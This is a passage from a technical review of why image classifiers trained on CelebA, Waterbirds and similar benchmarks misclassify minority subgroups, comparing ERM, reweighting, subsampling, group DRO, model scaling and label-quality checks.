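Increasing model size did much less harm when a strong penalty on the weights (λ = 0.1) kept the large models from fitting all of their training images. Their worst-group error was then much lower than with a weak penalty or none. A small network still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA, while larger models did better on Waterbirds.

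### Larger networks without upweighting

In the same experiments, model size made little difference to worst-group error under plain ERM. At every width, this error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. Average error kept falling as size increased, to 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds. A width-1 network's errors on blond men can be explained by how informative gender is about hair colour or by the order of learning, but not by memorised exceptions, because a network that small can't fit all of its training images.

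Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied ERM across a wider range of networks, including ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. They found no case in which a larger network clearly did worse on the worst subgroup. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error of a pretrained ResNet-152 was about 18% lower than that of a pretrained ResNet-18. Size had a negligible effect for pretrained networks on CelebA, and for networks trained from random weights on both datasets.

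In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues found a clearer benefit from larger models, but only when they balanced the classes, so that blond and non-blond images in CelebA, for example, counted equally. They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a newer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. With a suitable balancing method, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds kept rising with size, even among networks large enough to fit every training image. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger networks did no better or did worse. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with balanced classes, size helped more on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size, but larger ResNets did no better than smaller ones.

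### Why the results on size differ

Most of the apparent conflict over model size comes from differences in the training objective. With upweighting, Sagawa and colleagues' small models had good worst-group accuracy, but their larger models did not. With ERM, worst-group accuracy is poor even in a small model, so a larger one can't do much worse. LaBonte and colleagues describe Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 result as a finding about ERM on unbalanced classes, which makes the disagreement seem greater than it is.

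The range of model sizes also differs. The error in the upweighted models rose as they became large enough to fit every training image. Pham and colleagues trained their networks until they fitted all or nearly all of the images, so most of their comparisons are between networks already past this point.

Pretraining accounts for much of the rest. In the Waterbirds experiment of Sagawa and colleagues, the extra random features made it easier to memorise images but could not add information about birds that was missing from ResNet-18's representation. A pretrained ResNet-152, by contrast, has learned better features from ImageNet, many of them useful for recognising birds. ImageNet probably teaches a network less about hair colour, which would explain why larger pretrained ResNets did better on Waterbirds but not on CelebA. Increasing model size can therefore harm the minority by making memorisation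 easier or help it by providing better features.

### Discarding images instead of reweighting them

Another way to balance the subgroups is subsampling, or discarding images at random until every subgroup is the same size as the smallest. On CelebA this leaves 1,387 images in each subgroup, for a total of 3.4% of the training set. In the 2020 experiments, a large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best reweighted network, a small one trained on all the images, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. With subsampling, larger models had lower worst-group and average errors than smaller ones.

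Reweighting and subsampling both make gender uninformative and remove its early advantage, so they should work about equally well in a large network if nothing else caused the minority errors. The memorisation account predicts that subsampling works better. In the earlier example of 1,000 training images, a classifier based on the attribute had to memorise 50 images and one based on the core feature about 160. Reweighting doesn't change these counts, but if subsampling leaves only 50 majority images, they become 50 and 16, so the core feature needs less memorising.

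*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for max-margin classifiers. If the features have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, discarding data until the groups are equal in size lowers the worst-group error. As with geometric skew, this happens because a large group usually contains more extreme examples than a small one.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), reweighting also worked well in a large network, a pretrained ResNet-50. For each method, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings and used subgroup labels in the validation set to choose the best combination and decide when to stop training.

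| Training method | CelebA, worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% |
| Reweighted subgroups | 84.3% | 87.6% |
| Subsampled subgroups | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 86.9% | 87.1% |

Reweighting depended on early stopping and a strong penalty. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues considered only networks with a weak penalty and no early stopping, the worst-group accuracy of reweighting fell by 12 points on average over two image and two text datasets, while that of subsampling fell by only 1.5 points. The worst-group accuracy of reweighted networks also tended to peak early in training and then decline, while that of subsampled networks stayed fairly stable. In the 2019 experiments with ERM, by contrast, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was higher after long training than after a single pass.

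Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling, because the network sees every minority image many times before it has seen all the majority images. They say their best CelebA network had seen 44% of the majority images when it stopped after three passes, but their formula gives 44% for one pass and about 83% for three. The resemblance is therefore probably weaker than they suggest, and the short training may matter more.

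Their ERM worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 79.7%, is far above the usual 40% to 50%. Choosing the training settings by average accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points on average over the four datasets. The best ERM network for CelebA was trained with a strong weight penalty, which may have kept the margins on majority images from growing. Minimising average loss does not always leave half of the blond men misclassified, and the training settings can matter as much as the balance of the data.

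### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-off subgroup:

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

L_g is the average training loss in subgroup g. To minimise the largest L_g, Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 algorithm keeps a weight for each subgroup. At each step it samples a subgroup, multiplies that subgroup's weight by a number that grows with its loss, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. A subgroup that the network still gets wrong therefore gains weight, whereas ordinary reweighting keeps the weights fixed.

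| Training regime | Dataset | ERM, worst-group test accuracy | Group DRO, worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |

On CelebA, group DRO made no difference under standard training. A network that fits every training image has a loss close to zero in all four subgroups, so it nearly minimizes both the ERM and group DRO objectives. With a strong penalty, the network can't fit every image, and the two objectives lead to different mistakes. The penalty did not help ERM, which still made errors on blond men, but group DRO with the penalty classified at least 93.4% of every subgroup correctly in training and 86.7% in testing.

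Waterbirds is an exception to this account. Both methods fitted every training image, yet group DRO was 17 points better. The solution must therefore have depended on how training proceeded as well as the final fit. This is more consistent with the idea that what a network learns early has a lasting effect.

Even with a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds subgroup was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each subgroup's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the subgroup and C is a tuned constant. This term is larger for smaller subgroups, so training gave them more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, where the smallest subgroup has about 25 times as many images.

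In 2026, Octadion and colleagues tested whether such objectives improve the representation itself. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 with each objective, then trained a last layer on each network with plain ERM.

| Objective for the representation | CelebA, worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 39.6% | 51.6% |
| Reweighting | 36.4% | 46.6% |
| Group DRO | 47.0% | 73.8% |

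They also kept an ERM-trained representation fixed and changed only the last layer. Deep feature reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 41.6% to 85.1% on CelebA and from 51.0% to 81.2% on Waterbirds. Both improved accuracies are higher than any in the table for the same dataset, as we would expect if the network had learned the core feature but gave it too little weight. However, the advantage over group DRO was much smaller on Waterbirds than on CelebA, and a simpler way of balancing the last layer's data reached 75.3% on CelebA but only 63.2% on Waterbirds.

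Group DRO protects only the subgroups named in advance. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that however a population is divided into subgroups, at least one can be disadvantaged by being left out. When that subgroup is omitted, either group DRO need not improve on ERM at all, or one of its best solutions is worse for that subgroup than ERM. The theorem does not imply that every omitted subgroup suffers, but it shows that a method can shift errors onto a subgroup that nobody is measuring.

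### Balancing only the classes

Developers often know each image's class label but not attributes such as gender, so they can balance blond against non-blond images but not men against women. LaBonte and colleagues compared three ways of balancing classes: discarding images from the larger class, drawing images from the smaller class more often, and giving the smaller class more weight in the loss. The last two use every image and have the same effect on average.

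On CelebA, sampling blond images more often or giving them more weight helped at first, but worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training and ended up no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues trained for about three times as many steps as usual to make sure that the networks fitted the data. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on blond men, whose photographs the network saw far more often than under ERM. Stopping training at the right moment seemed to prevent the collapse.

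Discarding non-blond images worked better on CelebA, giving a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%. This is close to what gender's informativeness about hair colour would predict. Balancing the classes lowers the odds against blond hair for a man from 48 to 1 to about 8 to 1, which raises the ideal classifier's accuracy on blond men from 51% to 74% in the earlier model of noisy hair evidence. The match may be partly luck, since Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured 79.9% with a different network and more tuning. Drawing blond images more often changes the odds in the same way, but an ideal classifier would not get worse with longer training, so the collapse needs another explanation, such as memorisation.

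Discarding images had the opposite effect on Waterbirds. The larger class is landbirds, which includes one of the two small subgroups, landbirds on water. Cutting the landbirds to about a third reduces that subgroup from 184 images to about 56. In CelebA, both subgroups of the larger class are big, and all 1,387 images of blond men stay in the training set, so blond men rise from 0.9% to 2.9% of the training images.

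Combining the two approaches worked best on Waterbirds. LaBonte and colleagues discarded landbirds until they outnumbered waterbirds by only two to one, then sampled waterbirds more often to make up the difference. Worst-group accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 79.9% when they discarded nothing.

### Is the cause the correlation or a shortage of examples?

CelebA has only 1,387 training photographs of blond men, and people with more common combinations of sex and hair color far outnumber them. Subsampling the larger groups reduces this imbalance without adding photographs of blond men, yet the network then classifies about 85% of new photographs of them correctly, instead of fewer than half. A shortage of photographs of blond men therefore can't be the main cause of the failure on CelebA.

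The experiments of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues allow a similar comparison on Waterbirds, where the numbers are much smaller.

| Training images | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Share of images that break the pattern | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,795 | 184 | 56 | 5% | 85.5% |
| 2,226, with equal classes | About 56 | 56 | 5% | 82.4% |
| 224, with equal subgroups | 56 | 56 | 50% | 89.1% |

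Going from the first row to the second reduces the number of exceptions but not their share, and accuracy falls by about three points. Going from the second to the third removes about 2,000 images that follow the pattern, nine tenths of the data, and adds no exceptions, yet accuracy rises by almost seven points. Both the correlation and the number of examples matter here, but the correlation matters more. The result might differ for a network that starts from random weights, because a pretrained network can already recognise many birds and so needs fewer examples.

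Real subgroups can differ in more than size, so Sagawa and colleagues ran simulations in 2020 to exclude other differences. They used 3,000 artificial examples, each with 100 core numbers and 100 spurious numbers, and trained models of different sizes with the minority upweighted. In the basic version, 90% of the examples followed the usual pattern, and the noise in the core numbers had 100 times the variance of the noise in the spurious ones. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%.

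They then changed one property at a time:

- When half of the examples broke the pattern, large models did better on the worst group than any small one.
- When the spurious numbers became much noisier, large models also stopped doing worse than small ones. The harm from size appeared only when the spurious numbers were at least as informative as the core numbers.
- When the spurious numbers carried no information at all, a large model again had the lowest worst-group error, although the group sizes had not changed.

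Large models therefore failed only when the minority group was small and the attribute was informative. In small models, a larger majority raised the worst-group error, but a more informative attribute hardly affected it.

The core numbers in these simulations are very noisy, which leaves open whether the failure requires that noise. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues built a similar task in which the core number alone gives the wrong label for only about one example in 100 billion. The attribute matched the label in 90% of the examples and was four times as large as the core number, and 1,200 noise numbers made it possible to memorise examples. A linear classifier trained by ERM still relied mainly on the attribute and used the noise numbers to fit the exceptions. Subsampling led it to use the core number. Reweighting did too, but only with careful early stopping. The failure can therefore occur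 even when the core feature predicts the label almost perfectly, if exceptions are rare and the attribute is easy to use.

### Large pretrained vision and vision-language models

Newer models learn from far more images than ImageNet contains, but they can still misclassify minority subgroups when developers train a last layer on unbalanced data. Octadion and colleagues tested DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images, and another transformer, this one trained on ImageNet. When they trained a last layer on CelebA with ERM, both models' worst-group accuracy fell below the minimum the researchers had set for including a result in their main analysis.

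Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from images paired with captions. In zero-shot classification, they can classify a photograph without any training on the task by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". The small number of blond men in CelebA's training set then does not directly affect the classifier, although images and captions from the web may contain a similar association between blond hair and women.

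Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 vision-language models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Among the leading models they list, the highest worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 89.2%, about the same as group DRO with subgroup labels. Larger models tended to do better, but they also tended to have better training data. In 26 comparisons where only size differed, the larger model raised accuracy on ImageNet by an average of 2.6 points and lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 0.6 points.

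The training data mattered more. Models trained on DFN-5B, a filtered collection of web images, averaged 86.2% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 70.6% for models trained on the 400 million images behind the original CLIP. Some of this gap may come from differences between the models, but when Sarridis and colleagues compared models of the same design, larger and better-filtered datasets still tended to give better results.

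The study also used UrbanCars, a set of artificial images in which both the background and a nearby object can mislead the model about the type of car. In the matched comparisons, larger models had worst-group accuracy 4.2 points lower on average, though the results varied widely and almost as many models gained accuracy as lost it. Size helped most when the background and object both matched the type of car, and least when neither did. Larger models may therefore be better at using context, which helps only when the context matches the car.

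Zero-shot models also fail on Waterbirds. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports that one version of CLIP correctly classified 88.5% of landbirds on land but only 34.6% of landbirds on water. *StarFT* (2025) reports a gap of 61 points between average and worst-group accuracy for zero-shot models, and its own training method still left a gap of 50 points. The zero-shot models were not trained on the Waterbirds training set, so they must have learned the association between birds and backgrounds from other data.

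The subgroup gap thus persists in large pretrained models, but its size depends on the task. In the same 2025 tests of CLIP, the accuracy gap between photographs of women and men in one dataset fell from 6.0 points in the smallest model to 1.1 and 1.4 points in two larger ones. On UrbanCars, average accuracy stayed between 62% and 64% for all three models.

### Which explanation predicted which outcome

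In the table, "no prediction" means that the explanation is compatible with the outcome but gives no particular reason to expect it.

| Outcome | The attribute is informative | The easier cue comes first | The network memorises exceptions | The core feature gets too little weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM fails at every model size | Yes | Yes | Only in models that fit every image | No prediction |
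| Upweighting works in small models but not in large ones | Only the success | Only the success | Yes | No prediction |
| Subsampling works in large models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No prediction |
| Accuracy collapses in long class-balanced training | No | No | Yes | No prediction |
| On CelebA, balancing the last layer's data helps more than changing the representation | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Yes |

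## Do the findings hold for real attributes of people?

The conclusions from the CelebA experiments depend on the labels being right and on gender being what distinguishes blond men from blond women in the photographs. If either assumption is wrong, some of the errors on blond men have another cause. The same doubts apply to any classifier that does worse on one group of people, because an error rate doesn't show why the errors happen.

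### How reliable the hair-colour labels are

CelebA's creators say only that a professional labelling company annotated the images. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes the annotators as paid adult participants. Wu, Bezold and colleagues tested the labels in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), noting that the creators published neither the labelling procedure nor an estimate of its accuracy.

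They first had two people label the same 1,000 images independently. The two disagreed about blond hair on 101 images, compared with 23 for "male" and 3 for eyeglasses. Most of the 90% agreement on blond hair was about people who were not blond, since only about 15% of the people in CelebA are. If each annotator marked about 150 people as blond, they agreed on only about 100 of them.

Wu and colleagues then found 5,068 pairs of duplicate photographs in CelebA. The hair-colour labels conflicted in 112 pairs (2.2%). Random labels with the same share of blond people would have conflicted in about 27% of pairs, so the original annotators were fairly consistent. If mistakes on the two copies were independent, about 1.1% of the labels would be wrong. The true figure could be higher, because the same mistake on both copies would not show up as a conflict.

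If annotators wrongly marked 1% of non-blond people as blond, about 720 of the 22,880 training images labelled as blond women would be wrong (3%), compared with about 670 of the 1,387 labelled as blond men (48%). Wu and colleagues found this kind of imbalance for baldness, where 43.4% of the "bald" labels they checked were wrong, compared with only 0.41% of the "not bald" labels. They checked accuracy only for the twelve attributes on which their annotators agreed at least 95% of the time, which excludes blond hair.

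No study appears to have relabelled CelebA's blond men. The closest evidence comes from *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, in which the output of BLIP, a vision-language model, contradicted the hair label of 1,679 of the 3,839 training images near a network's decision boundary. Some of those labels were clearly wrong, while other images showed people whose hair colour is debatable. The 1,679 images make up about 1% of the training set, but BLIP can also be wrong, and the paper does not report how many show men.

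Broader estimates of CelebA's label quality are less relevant because they combine many attributes. Human evaluators in *MAAD-Face* (2020) judged 85% of the labels correct. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) estimates that 15% of the images are mislabelled. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels.

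### How much of the error could be mislabelling

Wrong test labels lower measured accuracy even for a classifier that uses no shortcut. If a man with brown hair has the label "blond", a classifier that correctly calls him "not blond" counts as wrong. Let q be the share of test images labelled "blond man" that show a man who is not blond, a the classifier's accuracy on the men who really are blond, and s its accuracy on the mislabelled ones. Then

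measured accuracy = (1 − q) · a + q · (1 − s)

A perfect classifier would score 1 − q. The network from *Just Train Twice* scored 47.2% on blond men. Solving for a, with s at 99%, gives its accuracy on the men who really are blond:

| Share of "blond man" labels that are wrong | Accuracy on men who are blond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 47% |
| 8% | 51% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 43%, as for "bald" | 83% |

The retraining results make it unlikely that the labels for blond men are as bad as those for bald people. If they were, mislabelling would account for most of the apparent failure. After Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer of their best network, it agreed with CelebA's labels on at least 92.2% of every subgroup. A network that judges hair correctly would disagree with every clearly wrong label, so at most about 8% of the blond men can have such labels. According to the table, that much mislabelling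 explains about four points of the network's 53% error rate.

This limit doesn't cover borderline cases, because a network can learn that annotators tend to call a certain shade of light brown "blond" and then agree with labels that other people would dispute. Many of the photographs of blond men could therefore show ambiguous hair, and the first explanation works best when they do.

### When the label itself depends on gender

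The network could also copy a bias in the labels. Park and He examined all 202,599 images for this problem, but for the label "Attractive" instead of hair colour, in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (May 2026). The label is highly subjective, and Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about it on 377 of 1,000 images. According to *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022), annotators applied it to 67.9% of the training images of women and 27.9% of those of men.

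Park and He grouped the other 39 attributes by how often they occur together. One group combines youth with make-up, jewellery and smiling, and another combines facial hair, grey hair and a heavier build with "male". They assigned each image to the group whose attributes it showed most fully, and estimated the probability of the label "Attractive":

| Dominant group of attributes | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
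| Youth, make-up, jewellery | 75% | 28% |
| Ageing, facial hair, heavier build | 6% | 10% |

Women were more likely to have the label overall, but the difference between the two groups of attributes was much larger for women. Park and He consider this consistent with a double standard. They do not claim that annotators would judge a man and a woman of similar appearance differently, because images in the same group can still differ in many ways and few women fall into the second group.

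They also trained a network to predict "Attractive". Its accuracy was highest for older men, at 92.0%, and was 81.2% for young women. But its average precision, which measures how well the network ranks people with the label above those without it, was 0.40 for older men and 0.95 for young women. Few older men have the label, so a network can be right about most of them by predicting that the label is absent. This rarity also partly explains the low average precision, so neither number shows that the network performs worse on older men.

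A label like this can't be checked against the image the way a hair-colour or bird label can. Equalised odds compares predictions with the labels, so a network that perfectly reproduced the annotators' double standard would have no gap. The audit does not show that the hair-colour labels have the same bias, but if annotators needed blonder hair before calling a man blond, subgroup accuracy would not reveal it either.

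### Does the network respond to the face or to the length of the hair?

In CelebA, many attributes vary with gender. Park and He's group of youthful attributes includes blond hair, wavy hair, lipstick and the absence of a beard. *DDB* (2025) points out that hair colour in CelebA is also correlated with the length and shape of the hair. A network that misclassifies blond men could therefore be relying on their short hair rather than anything in their faces.

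In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this by editing faces. They used an image generator to change features such as facial hair, jawline and skin texture from typically male to typically female or the reverse, while keeping hair colour the same. They started with 720 pairs, split evenly across the four subgroups, and kept the 230 that at least three of five human judges accepted. Five other people found that the apparent sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the edited images, and hair colour and smiling had stayed the same in about 96%.

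An ordinary network with 95.5% accuracy changed its hair-colour prediction on 10.3% of the pairs, so facial features affect the prediction. But the difference in accuracy between men and women with the same hair colour reached 47.1 points on the ordinary test set, presumably among blond people. If the face alone caused this gap, the edits should change at least 47% of the predictions for blond people. That would be about 24% overall if half of the pairs show blond people, which is more than twice the observed rate. The comparison is rough because the filtering may have left the subgroups uneven.

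Jung and colleagues then trained a network to give the same answer for both versions of each face. It changed its prediction on only 2.5% of the pairs, but the gap between men and women grew to 51.0 points. They attribute this gap to features correlated with sex that the edits don't change, such as hair length. They also prove that if the edits don't affect a network's predictions, the gap can be no larger than the effect of such a feature on those predictions. When they trained networks to rely less on the feature as well, both measures improved.

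*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) alters photographs to change the output of a hair-colour classifier and measures the effect on a gender classifier. For an ordinary network, changes that made the hair-colour classifier more likely to predict blond also made the gender classifier less likely to predict male. After training with group DRO, the relationship became slightly positive. This again links the hair-colour classifier to gendered features, but the gender classifier may itself use hair length.

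The four explanations work equally well if the attribute is short hair, or a mixture of short hair and male facial features. But the attribute the network uses affects which people it misclassifies. A network that uses hair length should also misclassify some blond women with short hair, and the four standard subgroups would not reveal this.

### Do the benchmarks measure reliance on an attribute?

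A low score for one subgroup does not show that a correlation in the dataset caused it. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) therefore sets three requirements for a benchmark: empirical risk minimization (ERM) should produce unequal accuracy across the subgroups, different remedies should produce different results, and benchmarks with a similar problem should rank the remedies similarly.

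To decide which benchmarks have a similar problem, they compare a network trained by ERM with one trained on reweighted subgroups. For the worst subgroup in the test set, they calculate

K = log [P(labels | images, reweighted network) / P(labels | images, ERM network)]

K is high if the correct labels are much more probable under the reweighted network. If reweighting makes no difference, K is zero, and the correlation is probably not the main source of difficulty. K rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, and fell when they made the shortcut less useful by adding noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds.

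| Benchmark | K | Standard deviation of subgroup accuracies under ERM |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA hair colour | 2.39 | 23.6 points |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 points |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 points |
| Animals or plants from Asia and Europe | 0.22 | 6.5 points |
| ImageNetBG (objects and backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.7 points |
| NICO++ (objects in varied contexts) | −0.47 | 11.1 points |

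CelebA has the highest K of the benchmarks listed. Subgroup differences in NICO++ are almost as large as in Waterbirds, but reweighting does not help. In the task with animals and plants, a simple classifier could not tell which continent an image came from, but accuracy differed between the subgroups. K was also low for Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. Networks can therefore do worse on images from some regions without using the region as a shortcut.

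These differences affect which remedy looks best. In Yang and colleagues' 2023 results, retraining the last layer was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. The rankings of methods on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. Both datasets meet Bell and colleagues' three requirements for a valid benchmark, whereas ImageNetBG meets none.

K also depends on factors other than the correlation. In CelebA, giving the four subgroups equal weight also gives blond people more weight overall, so part of the high K may come from the unequal class sizes. Wrong labels can also distort K, because a network that classifies a mislabelled image correctly gives the wrong label a low probability.

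A benchmark score also depends on who or what is in the minority subgroup. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in the minority subgroups of Waterbirds. The worst-group accuracy of Deng and colleagues' training method then fell by about 35%. Similarly, a classifier's accuracy on CelebA's 180 test photographs of blond men could be a poor guide to its accuracy on photographs of other blond men.

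### Age, grey hair and facial hair

Other face attributes show the same pattern of errors. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) reports the errors of a network that predicts whether people in CelebA are young or old. Women make up 39.5% of the old people but 55.0% of the old people the network misclassified. Men make up 31.6% of the young people but 57.1% of the young people it misclassified. An old woman was therefore about 1.9 times as likely as an old man to be misclassified as young, and a young man was about 2.9 times as likely as a young woman to be misclassified as old.

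A network that used gender as a cue for age would make these errors, but the counts don't show that this one did. A network that used only wrinkles could make them too, if make-up hid older women's wrinkles. The labels are also uncertain. Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about "young" on 169 of 1,000 images.

Grey hair reverses the usual association between hair colour and gender. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) used a task in which 3,208 of the 4,010 grey-haired people in the training set are men. It found that vision transformers had higher worst-group accuracy than a family of convolutional networks, and concluded that the transformers avoid learning such correlations. That conclusion does not hold for blond hair, where a vision transformer's worst-group accuracy was only 39.7%.

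Label errors could be a serious problem in the grey-hair task. Wu and colleagues found that 17% of CelebA's "grey hair" labels were wrong, which would be about 680 of the 4,010 in this task. Nobody has measured how these errors are divided between women and men, but if half were on women, 43% of the 802 women labelled grey-haired would be mislabelled, compared with 11% of the men.

Differences between ethnic groups can be just as large. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) tested an automatic facial-hair detector on photographs of 100 clean-shaven men from each of two groups. The detector correctly classified 81 of the Caucasian men but only 32 of the African-American men. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the test doesn't show what caused it. The detector might have learned a correlation between skin tone and beards, or its training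 data might have included too few dark-skinned men for it to recognise stubble on them.

*SHASAM* (Majee and Iyer, 2026) aims to make face classifiers fairer by training on equal numbers of two kinds of difficult image: those with the same label but a different sensitive attribute, and those with the same sensitive attribute but a different label. It reports improvements of up to 2.7 points in equalised odds and 3.5% in accuracy on CelebA and UTKFace. The method changes both the balance of the data and the loss, so these results do not settle the cause either. The gains could come from weakening a correlation or from learning more from rare examples.

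### Gender classifiers tested on altered faces

Researchers have separated the causes more clearly for gender classification. Several studies had found that commercial classifiers make more errors on women, especially those with darker skin. One of the test sets behind this finding, PPB, consists of real photographs in which skin tone and hair length are strongly correlated. It has few light-skinned women with short hair and few men with long hair, so researchers can't use it to tell which of the two attributes matters.

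*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) used synthetic faces instead, changing one attribute at a time. Its classifiers had error patterns on PPB similar to those of the commercial ones. On 5,335 synthetic images of adults, they made more errors on women with shorter hair, but hair length hardly affected errors on men. Skin tone had no consistent effect. Among women with long hair, for example, the error rates for light and dark skin did not differ significantly. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) summarises the study as finding effects of gender, hair length, age and facial hair, but not of skin colour.

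This is good evidence that the classifiers used hair length, because the altered faces differed in little else. It also shows how a gap between ethnic groups can arise without the network using skin tone. If short hair is more common among the dark-skinned women in a test set than among the light-skinned women, a classifier that treats short hair as a sign of being male will make more errors on the dark-skinned women. A remedy aimed at skin tone would not address the cause of these errors.

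The result depends on the quality of the synthetic faces. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) warns that the generators used for such edits are trained on biased collections of celebrity photographs, and often change other features along with the intended one. Its own experiment instead shifts the colours of a real face along the range of human skin tones, without using a generator. A separate experiment removes all information about hair length to test whether accuracy remains unequal.

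### A shortcut in chest X-rays

Izmailov and colleagues also describe a medical example, first reported by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In CXR-14, a large collection of chest X-rays, many of the images labelled "pneumothorax" show patients who already have a drain, including 300 of the 504 in the validation set. Networks trained on this collection are much worse at detecting a pneumothorax in patients without a drain, who are still waiting for treatment.

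Both teams conclude that the networks use the drain as a shortcut. The difference in accuracy alone does not prove this, because a collapsed lung may look different after treatment. A more direct test would be to erase the drain from an X-ray and check whether the prediction changes.

Retraining the last layer helped much less here than on CelebA. As far as Izmailov and colleagues know, the collection contains no X-rays of patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, so they could not build a balanced set in which a drain did not predict a pneumothorax. CelebA, by contrast, has at least some photographs of every combination of gender and hair colour.

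The chest drain example shows that shortcuts can occur in medical images. Because a drain is not a sensitive attribute, the example does not show that a network uses a patient's sex, age or ethnicity. CheXpert's high K and large subgroup differences indicate that reweighting helps the worst subgroup, but they do not identify which features the network uses, so they do not show that it uses these attributes either.

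### Telling a learned correlation from scarce data and bad labels

A low accuracy for one group of people can come from a learned correlation, from too few examples, or from worse labels. Each calls for a different test:

| Possible cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The network learned a correlation with the attribute | Change only the attribute in test images, or remove the correlation from the training set without adding minority images | Predictions change, or the gap shrinks |
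| There are too few examples of the group | Make the subgroups equal in size, then increase all of them together | The group's accuracy starts low and rises with more images |
| The group's labels are worse | Have several people relabel a sample from every subgroup, without seeing the old labels, and score the same predictions again | The gap shrinks without any retraining |

The subgroups must be equal in size before testing whether scarce data causes the errors, because otherwise adding images of the minority would also weaken the correlation. The subsampling results for CelebA suggest that the classifier learned a correlation, but they do not show whether it involves gender or hair length, since discarding images weakens the link between hair colour and each of them.

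A very small subgroup makes all three tests less reliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* deliberately used small datasets with strong correlations, as might occur in medicine. Its validation sets contained too few minority images to reliably identify the best model or training settings.

Relabelling can also reveal errors that the network has learned from its training labels. Wu and colleagues corrected CelebA's "mouth slightly open" labels after finding that 20.9% of the "no" labels were wrong but only 1.6% of the "yes" labels. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) then trained one ResNet-50 on the original labels and another on the corrected ones, and scored both on the corrected labels. Training on the corrected labels improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 10.18%. The error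 rate in the original labels varied with smiling, blur and high cheekbones, so a network trained on them can learn a correlation that exists only because of annotators' mistakes.

If the test labels contain the same mistakes, the scores can favour the wrong method. Adriaensen and colleagues showed this with records of 856 students whose exam results were known. In an earlier study, other researchers had prompted people to underrate the male students, then asked them to predict who would pass. Adriaensen and colleagues trained several classifiers on these biased predictions. Their own method, which models the bias, was the most accurate of the fairness methods when scored on the real exam results. The competing methods appeared better when the biased predictions were used as the test labels.
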